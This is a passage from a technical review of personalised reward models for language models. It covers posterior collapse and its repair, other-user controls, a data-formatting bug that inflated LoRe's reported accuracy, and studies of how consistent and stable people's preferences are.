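Here μ and ℓ are the encoder's mean and log-variance for the real user, μ_swap and ℓ_swap are those for the opposite user, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first term is 0 when the means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point in the same direction, as they do after collapse. The second is 0 when the log-variances point in the same direction. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1, so the means matter most. This loss acts only on the encoder, so a reward model could still ignore the user variable even when both terms are 0.

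The second component replaces the single-peaked bell curve with a more flexible distribution. It draws a z from the bell curve and passes it through two steps, each of which rescales and shifts every component by amounts that depend on the components before it. This is an inverse autoregressive flow, an established technique that can produce distributions with several peaks. For this purpose the encoder outputs an additional vector c, and Kim and Kim split it into two parts:

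c_d = ½(c − c_swap), c_s = ½(c + c_swap).

If c is (3, 1) for the real user and (−1, 1) for the opposite user, then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). Swapping the labels reverses the sign of c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. The flow uses c_d only for the shifts and c_s only for the scales, which helps preserve the mirror pattern.

The third component changes how z enters the reward model. The original method joined z to the response's embedding. The new version uses z to set a scale and a shift for each dimension of the embedding, so z can strengthen or weaken particular features of the response. Kim and Kim intend z to have less influence when the user's tastes are unclear.

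The table gives held-out accuracy at the middle penalty weight, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 3B, two types | 3B, four types | 8B, two types | 8B, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 62.25% | 57.07% | 62.59% | 57.40% |
| Variational preference learning | 62.37% | 57.03% | 62.66% | 57.14% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.28% | 61.56% | 63.71% | 62.21% |

With four types, the repair adds 4.5 to 5 percentage points to the pooled model's accuracy. With two types, it adds only about one point, even though more than 90% of the dimensions are active. This gain is larger than the variation between runs, and it is concentrated on disputed pairs, since knowing the user's type can't help much where the types agree. If half the pairs are disputed, one point overall corresponds to two points on those pairs, which is still a small gain from inferring a 1,024-component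 description of each user. The extra computation increases training time by less than 2%.

The flow seems to matter most. With the 8-billion-parameter model and four types, every version without it stayed at about 57% accuracy and had no active dimensions. The flow alone reached 59.1%. Adding either the mirror loss or the new conditioning raised accuracy to about 62.1%, and adding both raised it to 62.2%. The mirror loss mattered more with the smaller model, where removing it from the full method lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

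When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the choices, the full method still scored 61.4%. Without the new conditioning, it scored 58.1%, even though 80% of the dimensions remained active. With only two to four comparisons per user, the full method's lead over the pooled model shrank to 1.2 points.

Collapse also occurred in a later system that used the mirror loss without the flow. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) infers a person's values from survey answers with a version of variational preference learning. In the search for good settings, 6 of 15 training runs collapsed, despite other precautions such as introducing the penalty gradually. The collapsed runs had about ten times the validation loss of the successful ones, and no run fell in between. All three runs with a 32-component variable succeeded, compared with two of six with 16 components and four of six with 64. Xu and colleagues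 chose 32 for this reason, but three runs are too few to show that this size is safe.

### Giving users somebody else's variable

The other-user control tests the whole model instead of just the encoder. It gives each user the variable fitted to another user and checks whether predictions get worse. It needs no further training and works for any method with a user variable, including reward factorisation, which has no encoder to inspect.

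In the earlier example, 60% of people like detailed responses and 40% like concise ones. A model given the right user variable predicts 90% of choices correctly. A randomly chosen stranger has the same taste as the user with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, so swapping in a stranger's variable lowers accuracy to 0.52 × 90% + 0.48 × 10%, or about 52%. This 38-point drop shows that the model uses the variable, but it overstates the benefit of personalisation because a stranger's variable makes predictions worse than no variable at all. A pooled model, which has no user variable, would reach 58%, so the true benefit is 32 points.

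Xu and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with the user's own variable, another person's, and one that represents the average user or no particular user. The datasets were simulated food preferences, the World Values Survey for the United States and Britain, and PrimeX, a survey in which 18 answers about a person's general view of the world are used to predict more specific opinions.

| Data | Own variable | Generic variable | Another person's |
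|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated food preferences | 62.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| World Values Survey | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| PrimeX | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.2% |

The model clearly uses the variable on all three datasets. On the food data, the effect is nearly as large as it could be, because the simulated users choose so noisily that even a model given their true tastes would score only 66%. On the World Values Survey, the model scores 6.2 points higher with the user's own variable than with the generic one, and 8.7 points higher than with another person's, so another person's variable is worse than the generic one. On PrimeX, the benefit over the generic variable is less than two points.

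### A control that found no effect

Ma, Zhang and Zhao ran the other-user control in their September 2026 study of choosing between drafts and got a very different result. They used XRec, a benchmark in which a language model explains why a product or business on Amazon, Yelp or Google would suit a user. For each user, they took up to eight earlier interactions and built comparisons from the policy's own drafts. The "chosen" draft was the one with the higher ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the draft and the user's own text.

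Several methods, including variational preference learning, PAL, PReF and LoRe, were then fitted to these comparisons, and each picked the best of 64 new drafts. Swapping the fitted parameters between users, or the examples that a method used in their place, changed the ROUGE-L score of the selected drafts by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. On the Amazon data, variational preference learning scored 0.263, while an untrained judge that chose almost at random scored about 0.20. The methods had learned a lot about which drafts tend to resemble users' writing, but almost none of it was specific to the individual user.

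Posterior collapse could explain this for variational preference learning, but not for PAL, PReF or LoRe, which have no KL penalty pulling an encoder towards a prior. The same result across such different methods suggests that the task is the cause. Ma, Zhang and Zhao's explanation is that every draft was already personalised, because the policy had the user's profile in its prompt. If all 64 drafts suit the user about equally well, a user variable is little help in choosing between them.

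The labels may matter just as much, because no user chose between these drafts. One draft can score higher on ROUGE-L because it happens to contain a few more of the user's words, and that difference may not reflect any consistent taste.

The results from Xu and colleagues also suggest that whether a model uses the variable depends on the task. When they applied the same control to PAL and LoRe, accuracy fell by 9.3 and 8.4 points respectively on the food preferences, and by 2.1 and 1.0 points on PrimeX. Both methods can evidently use a user variable when the choices reflect personal preferences they can learn. The comparison isn't perfect, because predicting survey answers is easier to personalise than choosing between similar paragraphs. When Xu and colleagues had a language model write about PrimeX topics, using the person's own variable instead of the average one made the text agree with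 that person's opinion only 1.2 percentage points more often.

The methods may still be partly at fault. In the ranking study, they used fixed embeddings as input and had only about 2.8 million trainable weights, so larger reward models might have detected personal differences that these missed. A more decisive experiment would remove the profile from the prompt, have users choose between the drafts themselves, and repeat the control. If swapping users' variables still made no difference, the methods would be the more likely cause.

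### Which check to run first

The most efficient approach for a practitioner is to start with whichever test of the whole model takes the least work, and to inspect the encoder only if the model fails that test.

1. Rescore held-out comparisons with other users' variables, if possible on pairs where people are known to disagree. Easy pairs can hide an effect.
2. If accuracy falls, compare the model with a pooled one trained on the same data, over several training runs. The variable is worth keeping only if the personalised model is ahead.
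3. If accuracy doesn't fall and the method has an encoder, count the active dimensions. If there are none, the posterior has collapsed, and a different penalty weight or Kim and Kim's repair may help.
4. If many dimensions are active, swap the chosen and rejected responses. An encoder whose output stays the same is describing the questions and not the answers. If its output changes, the fault probably lies in how the reward model uses the variable.
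5. If the cause is still unclear, or the method has no encoder, add simulated users with opposite tastes to the same data and train again. If the other-user control now shows a clear drop, the method works and the original choices probably contain too little personal taste to learn from.

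## Do people's preferences fit in a few shared dimensions?

A user variable with six or eight components can describe people's tastes only if those tastes differ in a small number of ways. Bose and colleagues express this as an assumption that a table of rewards, with a row for each user and a column for each possible pair of prompt and response, has low rank. This means that every row is a weighted sum of a few base functions, far fewer than there are users.

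Modelling every user's reward function as a weighted sum of the same few base functions is a strong claim about people. With two base functions, suppose user A has weights (1, 0), user B has (0, 1) and user C has (2, −1). The difference in reward between any two responses is then, for C, twice A's difference minus B's. If A's difference is 1 and B's is 0.5, C's is 1.5, whether the responses concern poetry, tax or childcare. Under this model, A's and B's preferences, together with two weights per person, determine everyone's preferences on every topic.

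The methods rely on three separate claims: that people differ, that their differences have few dimensions, and that the available choices are enough to recover those differences. A thousand people who each have strong views on a different obscure subject differ in a thousand dimensions, and knowing the views of 999 of them reveals nothing about the last person's. If a thousand people differ only in how much detail they like, their differences have one dimension. But if each of them picks the kind of response they favour only 52% of the time, working out which kind one person favours with 95% reliability takes about 1,700 of that person's choices.

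The evidence about how many dimensions people's preferences have is much weaker than citations suggest. Bose and colleagues assumed that preferences are low-rank, meaning that they fit in a few shared dimensions, but *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) cites their method, LoRe, as part of a line of work that "observes" this.

### Simulated users have few dimensions by construction

Each simulated user in UltraFeedback-P cares about one of two or four scored attributes, so there are only two or four distinct reward functions, however many users a researcher creates. In PersonalLLM, a user's reward is a weighted sum of the scores from ten existing reward models, so rewards vary along at most ten dimensions, again regardless of the number of users.

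In HelpSteer2, another common benchmark, human raters scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the users are simulated. Researchers create each user by drawing weights on those five scores, so users' preferences vary along at most five dimensions. Success on such data shows that a method can recover low-dimensional structure when it exists, but it isn't evidence that real people's preferences have that structure.

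The size of the gain also depends on how much researchers make the simulated users differ. In the PersonalLLM tests by Lee and colleagues, their method beat a pooled model by 4.9 percentage points when each user closely followed one of the ten reward models, by 4.0 points at an intermediate setting, and by 1.9 points when users were most alike. The simulation can't show which setting best matches real people.

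Low dimension can also come from the embedding a reward model uses. Eldagla and colleagues took eleven named concepts and found a direction for each in an embedding by comparing responses that were high and low in that concept. The effective rank of these directions was 3.48, compared with 11 for eleven unrelated directions of equal strength. The directions for "safety" and "values" almost coincided, with a cosine of 0.98, so a reward that is linear in this embedding could hardly serve a user who cared about one and not the other.

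### The formatting error behind LoRe's results

LoRe's published result on PRISM seemed to provide the missing evidence from real people. LoRe was 71.0% accurate, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model, and it was as accurate for new users as for known ones. Each person supplied fewer than four examples on average. If so few examples were enough to infer a new user's preferences, people's preferences would have to be very simple.

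Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. It stored each chosen response as a piece of text and each rejected response as a list containing a piece of text. When the code prepared these for the language model, it wrote out the list as the programming language Python displays it, with brackets and quotation marks. A chosen response might read

Paris is the capital.

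and the rejected one

['Lyon is the capital.']

The embeddings captured this difference in formatting, so the reward model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. All the base functions converged on the direction that encoded the formatting. The held-out comparisons had the same error, so testing on them didn't expose it. New users were no harder to predict than known ones, because every base function detected brackets and so any blend of them did too.

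The released code gave a held-out accuracy of about 98%, much higher than the published 71.0%. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses as plain text and discarded the 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response, accuracy fell to about 59%, roughly that of the pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings. After corresponding with Bose and colleagues, they attribute the discrepancy between the published accuracies and their own to the preprocessing error.

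They also corrected a second mistake. The code was supposed to extract the direction that the pretrained model uses to score responses, but it loaded the model without its scoring layer and took a column from an unrelated internal layer. This column had served as both the baseline and the point towards which an optional penalty pulled the base functions.

Later tests by other groups fit this account. Lee and colleagues found no gain from LoRe on PRISM. On the Reddit summaries, they found that LoRe beat a pooled model by 1.8 points with 100 comparisons per known user and by 0.8 with 150. The original paper reported leads of 5.6 and 2.8, but Lee and colleagues used a much smaller language model. The other-user control would probably have exposed the error at once, because another user's weights would have predicted each user's choices just as well as their own.

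### Separating the shared reward from the personal one

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to measure how much the personal part of a factorised reward contributes. They split each user's weights in two:

r(x, y, u) = (w̄ + δᵤ) · φ(x, y).

Here φ is the list of base functions, w̄ is the set of weights shared by all users, and δᵤ is user u's departure from those weights. The weights can be positive or negative. Training fits all the parts together, with separate penalties on the size of the population reward and of the personal departures.

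Suppose the population weights on detail and warmth are (1, 0.5), and one of two responses is ahead by 1 on detail and behind by 1 on warmth. Under the population reward, that response scores 0.5 higher than the other. For a user with δᵤ = (−0.4, 0.3), the total weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the same response scores 0.2 lower, so the personal term reverses the prediction. Setting every δᵤ to zero undoes all such reversals, and held-out accuracy will fall if they were right more often than wrong.

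This test isolates the effect of individual taste better than comparing a personalised model with a separately trained pooled one, because the base functions and population weights stay the same. Two separately trained models can also differ in ways unrelated to individual taste, such as how strongly they overfit.

The main test used 200 annotators from Community Alignment. Zhang and colleagues had told them to follow their own opinions instead of an external rubric, so shared instructions can't easily explain agreement between them. With five or more base functions, the full model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, while the corrected version of LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. LoRe had largely memorised its data, with 99.5% accuracy on the training pairs and 61% on the held-out ones. The full model scored 72.5% on the training pairs and 67% on the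 held-out ones.

Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the whole gain over the pretrained model came from the population reward. The result did not change when the penalty on the personal terms was weakened or removed, or when the test was restricted to the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a reward fitted to another user.

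To test the model on new users, Eldagla and colleagues fitted it to 140 people, froze the base functions and population weights, and learned only δᵤ for the other 60. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Choices from each new user | Population reward only | With a personal term | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
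| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

Adaptation never beat giving the new user the population reward, regardless of how many choices it used. It did worse with five choices, but the loss was no larger than the variation between runs, so it's weak evidence of harm. The population reward worked well for these people, beating the pretrained model by 2.9 points.

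Eldagla and colleagues split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a population reward to each. The reward from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own reward. But the population reward fitted to PRISM did not carry over to Community Alignment, where it was right on 59.8% of pairs, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model. A population reward reflects the people, prompts and responses in its dataset, and the result doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

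Held-out accuracy could miss some benefits of a personal term. It changes only when the term reverses a prediction, so it would not change if probabilities became more realistic without crossing 0.5. Averaging over users can also hide gains for a small group. If one user in fifty gained ten points, overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, about as much as the result varied between runs.

### Could the method have found personal tastes?

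A null result means little if the method can't detect personal tastes that exist, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on two datasets to which they had added such tastes.

The first dataset had 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All the users judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, so a single reward could not do well just by recognising which user a response was written for. On one split of the data, a user's own fitted reward was 91% accurate, while one reward for everybody was 52% accurate. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was more accurate than another user's by 40 percentage points. On the real datasets the difference was about zero.

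The second test used the real embeddings of PRISM's responses with simulated preferences. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction in the embedding, removed any existing preference along it, and divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences along that direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted signal to about 0.83 with it. A user's own reward scored 0.88 and a single reward for everyone scored 0.57. The result was similar whether the direction was random or represented confidence or fluency. PRISM therefore has enough choices per person to detect a preference of this kind.

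The planted taste was very strong, though. Its size was half the typical distance between the embeddings of two responses to the same prompt. These embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so two responses normally differ along a random direction by only about 1/64 of that distance, and the planted difference was about 32 times larger. The only other strength reported was eight times greater. The test shows that the method would find two groups with strongly opposed tastes, but not whether it would find a mild preference for warmth.

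Both tests also assigned users tastes that were linear in the embedding and had few dimensions. The method could miss tastes of another form entirely. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to give each response a single score for all users. Such a model may discard features that only some people care about. Even among the simulated users, the method matched only about half to their own assigned tastes rather than another user's.

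Eldagla and colleagues describe their null result as a finding about what their method can recover from these embeddings and this amount of data, not as evidence that individual preferences don't exist. Their experiments used one pretrained model and two datasets. The result is hard to reconcile with large, stable, linear differences between users, but it is compatible with weak preferences, preferences that have too many dimensions for the data, or people who answer inconsistently.

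### Training users must reveal the dimensions that matter

Even if people's tastes vary along only a few dimensions, the people in the training data may not reveal all of them. Suppose the base functions are detail and warmth, and a prompt has three possible responses.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Reward with weights (1, 1) | Reward with weights (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
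| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If every training user gives detail and warmth equal weight, they all like A and C equally and prefer both to B. Their choices therefore reveal only the sum of detail and warmth. A new user with weights of −1 for detail and 1 for warmth likes C best and A least. The sums for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 3, and multiplying them by a personal weight can't put the responses in that order. More choices from the new user wouldn't help unless the base functions changed.

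Kang's theorem on user diversity makes this precise with the matrix

G = average over users of λλᵀ,

where λ is a user's list of weights. If an error in the base functions changes a response's values by g, the average squared error in users' rewards is gᵀGg. When every user has weights (1, 1), this is zero for g = (1, −1), because the two changes cancel out for everybody. The smallest eigenvalue of G measures how visible the least visible direction is. It is 0 in this example, 0.005 if 1% of users care only about detail, and 0.19 if half of them do. A rare taste can thus satisfy the requirement formally while contributing very little information.

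Kang proves that the total loss from inferior responses stays below a fixed limit if G has no zero eigenvalue. The exact condition for this is weaker, because it requires users to reveal only the errors that could change somebody's best response. When that condition fails, the loss grows at least logarithmically.

The theorem is less relevant to new users than the example suggests, because Kang assumes a fixed, finite set of users. An error that affects none of their rewards can't change their best responses. Together with Kang's other assumptions (a closed and bounded set of candidate models, and a clear margin between each user's best response and the rest), this seems to guarantee that the diversity condition always holds. The logarithmic lower bound would then never apply. Kang states the guarantee for choices collected in advance without mentioning diversity. Regardless of the theorem,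 a model can't learn a distinction that nobody in the training data cares about.

A fixed limit on the total loss can still be high. Kang simulated ten users whose tastes covered all ten dimensions of the reward, with 400,000 rounds of feedback. In the run that settled soonest, the last mistake came in round 102,781, by which time each user had made about 10,000 choices, compared with 19 for the median participant in PRISM. In the other two runs, the last mistake came after more than 225,000 and 379,000 rounds.

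### Studies in which personalised models do better

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports gains for real people on two datasets. Because each user supplies few choices, the method adds responses that nobody has compared. The model estimates whether each user would like these responses, then trains on its own confident estimates.

Ordinary reward scores aren't suitable for labelling single responses as liked or disliked. Suppose a user's chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The scores rank both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the responses this user likes from those they don't. PerSPL adds a small penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which pushes both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. It then fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that the user would have chosen the response.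 Responses with a high probability become positive examples, those with a low probability become negative examples, and the rest are ignored. PerSPL then retrains the model from scratch on the original and added data, and repeats the process.

As in LoRe, the reward is a blend of shared base functions, with only two used on each real dataset. The table gives held-out accuracy averaged over five runs. Known annotators supplied 100 comparisons each on Reddit and 25 on Chatbot Arena, while new annotators supplied 50 and 12.

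| Method | Reddit, known users | Reddit, new users | Chatbot Arena, known users | Chatbot Arena, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 64.5% | 64.6% | 80.3% | 76.9% |
| Pooled reward model | 63.2% | 64.3% | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| LoRe | 65.3% | 68.4% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| PerSPL, labelled comparisons only | 69.5% | 69.7% | – | – |
| PerSPL | 70.7% | 70.1% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

PerSPL's lead of 7.5 points over the pooled model for known Reddit users is weaker evidence against the null result than it seems, because the pooled model did slightly worse than the pretrained model it was meant to improve. The pooled model may well have overfitted, since it had only 2,000 comparisons to learn from and each response's embedding contains 4,096 numbers.

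The version in the fourth row of the table uses no added responses and no penalty on average scores, so it has the same kind of reward and the same labelled data as LoRe, but it still beats LoRe by 4.2 points for known Reddit users. Training details unrelated to individual taste can evidently move accuracy by several points, and a pooled model trained with equal care might have gained as much. Xu, Wei and colleagues also left out existing methods that train a pooled model on unlabelled responses, so the comparison doesn't show whether the added data help because they are personal.

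Large personal differences would be surprising in the Reddit data, because the organisers had selected annotators who agreed with them. Chatbot Arena is a better source of data on personal taste, but the test has only 38 people and 571 held-out comparisons. A lead of 2.8 percentage points over the pooled model amounts to roughly 16 of those comparisons.

It is also unclear how much the personal weights contribute to the gains that Lee and colleagues report. Besides its small lead on PRISM, their method beat the pooled model by 2.0 points on the Reddit summaries with 150 comparisons per known user. When they removed the step that makes predictions more cautious if the base functions disagree, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the pooled model's 60.1%. The method still used personal weights, so the weights alone were not enough to produce a gain. The cautious step may help by using the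 weights better or simply by reducing overfitting.

Better evidence for personal terms comes from tests that keep the model fixed and change only the information about the user. VISTA, the survey model, predicted answers to the World Values Survey better with a person's own variable than with a generic one. P-GenRM did better on PRISM with a user's own history than with the histories of similar users.

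These tests differ from Eldagla and colleagues' in what people judge and in how they represent a user. Survey questions about values cover subjects that people disagree about, whereas two chatbot responses often differ in qualities that nearly everyone wants. The PRISM data for P-GenRM contained only pairs on which AI judges had disagreed, which probably removed many of the easy cases. P-GenRM also takes the user's past choices as text, so it can detect preferences that a few weights on a frozen embedding would miss.

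The Reddit data would allow a stricter test of PerSPL, because the 40 annotators averaged about 4,000 comparisons each. Researchers could fit the model as before, replace each annotator's blend with the average blend, and measure how much of the 7.5-point lead remains.

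## Are a person's preferences stable enough to learn?

Suppose a user compares the same two answers twice, picking the detailed one on Monday and the concise one on Thursday. The change could be random error, such as a careless click. The user's preference could depend on context, if they were studying on Monday and in a hurry on Thursday. Their taste could have changed permanently. Or they may never have preferred either answer, and picked one only because the task required it.

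With a fixed user variable, all four cases have the same effect, because one choice in each direction moves the estimated preference towards indifference. But each case produces a different pattern when people answer the same question several times, and each has a different remedy.

| Cause | What repeated questions would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Equally many mismatches after an hour or a month | More choices from the user |
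| Dependence on context | Answers that match within a situation but differ between situations | Weights that depend on the situation |
| Real change | Fewer matches as the gap grows, then a new settled answer | More weight on recent choices |
| No underlying preference | About 50% matches, or answers that follow the wording or layout | Leaving the answers out |

For each user, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) fits a few weights on shared reward functions. It lists the assumption that users' tastes don't change among its limitations, and notes that existing benchmarks mainly capture preferences at a single point in time.

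### How often do people make the same choice again?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

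Suppose people have a favoured answer in every pair and pick it with the same probability p each time. Two independent choices on the same pair then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. At that value of p, no model could predict more than 80% of single choices, because even a model that always predicted the favoured answer would be wrong whenever the user picked the other one.

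The same noise limits how much a user's choices reveal about their preferences. If the user picks the favoured answer with probability 0.8, each choice between two answers carries at most 0.28 bits of information, because noise takes up the other 0.72 of a possible 1 bit. Ten choices therefore carry at most 2.8 bits, enough to distinguish about seven equally common types of user. In practice they carry less, because questions overlap in what they reveal.

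The assumption of equal noise affects both the limit on accuracy and the amount of information in each choice. At the other extreme, people could be perfectly consistent on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Their choices would still match 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.32), but the best possible accuracy would be only 68%. Ten choices would carry up to 3.6 bits, because each consistent choice would carry a full bit. For 68% agreement, the limit on accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80%.

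The sample is also very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would be about 57% to 77%. With equal noise, p could then be between 0.68 and 0.87, and ten choices could carry between 1.0 and 4.4 bits. The calculation also treats every mismatch as a reversal, although the rating scale included "about the same".

Strong preferences were more stable. When participants had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better. A model could predict strong preferences more accurately than participants repeated them, because both the first and the repeated choices are noisy. If they are equally noisy, 73.9% agreement would allow an accuracy of up to 84.6%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead compares its model's 72.8% accuracy on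 strong preferences with the 73.9%, which makes the model look almost as good as possible.

A personalised reward model typically predicts about 62% of choices on PRISM. If PRISM's participants were as consistent as these ten people, noise in their choices would account for between about half and five-sixths of the model's errors, and the rest would come from tastes it had failed to learn.

People seem to give more consistent ratings when they are judging something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale.

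### Harder questions and drifting models

A larger study found that how stable a person's preferences are depends heavily on the question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order.

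On average, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer to the same comparison. People were most consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient, and less consistent when the features conflicted. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 68% agreement in the memory study, which is the rate at which two answers match. If everyone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two answers from the same person match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A 6% rate corresponds to 89% agreement.

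To look for real change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and measured how often each person's models made the same predictions. Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 noisy choices can't determine eight weights precisely, but it should not depend on the time between sessions. The models agreed less as the gap grew, which suggests that some people's priorities had changed, although the effect was weak (rank correlation −0.12).

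People with less stable preferences were also harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers and the consistency of their fitted models. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the unstable half on both measures than for the 147 in the stable half on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew with the number of questions since training.

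Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and a model should follow their later choices only in the first case. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly correlated. The psychologist Paul Slovic described a related problem, in which people construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

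Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (such as a misread task) and genuine preferences. They recommend leaving out or downweighting non-attitudes, treating constructed preferences with caution, fixing the tasks that produce artefacts, and training on genuine preferences.

Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases, or 20%. In 44 of the 136, the prompt and response were exactly the same. They classed 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later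 at 54.

These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. The inconsistent ratings of greetings were all classified as non-attitudes, but this follows from the classification rule, which depends partly on content and treats a greeting as giving no basis for a preference. PRISM's participants also rated opening answers side by side, so the same reply could score lower beside better ones even if the participant's taste had not changed.

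The second dataset, PluriHarms, can be used to test the effect of wording. A hundred people rated how harmful various requests were. On pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

Less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a systematic bias that doesn't simply average out. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

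### What choice blindness shows

People may not notice when someone misreports their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected response in detail.

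This effect, called choice blindness, shows that a person's explanation of a choice can be unreliable. It also suggests that users might not notice errors in a stored record of their preferences. But participants didn't choose again, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how often preferences are unstable or labels are wrong. The figure may also overstate how many swaps went unnoticed. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine described it afterwards even though they hadn't reported any swap at the time.

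### Does noise matter if the model already allows for it?

The Bradley–Terry model already treats each choice as random. If a user picks the favoured answer with probability 0.8, the model represents this as a reward difference of 1.39 between the two answers, and with enough data it can estimate that difference correctly. The noise level can vary between questions as well as between annotators.

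Random noise does little damage to a pooled model's rankings. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on an unaltered test set by only 0.9 percentage points. The smaller of two models stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels reversed, and fell to chance when half were reversed.

If people choose response A over B with probability 0.9, and 20% of the labels are then reversed, A wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. A model trained on the noisy data still ranks the two correctly, but A's lead in log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.05. In Wu's experiments, the average lead halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. A reward model can therefore lose much of its ability to separate good responses from bad ones with little drop in accuracy.

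A personal model can't rely on large numbers of answers in the same way. If someone with no preference about detail answers ten questions on it at random, there is an 11% chance that at least eight answers will point in the same direction and suggest a clear preference. A prior that pulls estimates towards the average user reduces this error but makes real, weak preferences harder to learn.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that a noise model also treats different problems as one. If wording changes people's answers, a model may learn to reward the wording. This is a good reason to test different phrasings, but it doesn't rule out probabilistic models, which can include wording as an input. These models can also correctly predict 50% for a person with no preference.

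### Context and change over time

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much people vary between contexts. They took three posts, each from a different forum, by each of 1,667 Reddit users. For each post, they had GPT-4o complete personality and values questionnaires as if it were the author. Between 72% and 74% of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person, and the remaining 26–28% was between people.

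The result is weak evidence about preferences. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that the within-person share includes measurement noise. That noise may be large, because two ways of scoring the same posts on the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06. The scores also describe how people come across in writing, which may have little to do with the answers they prefer.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of real change. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. At each survey, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events analysed, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

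Some of these ratings would have changed even without the events. The analysis does not separately estimate ordinary noise, and it leaves out events that participants cancelled or postponed. Those cases could serve as a control, because if ratings changed just as much when the planned event did not happen, the events would not be the cause. The sample was also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

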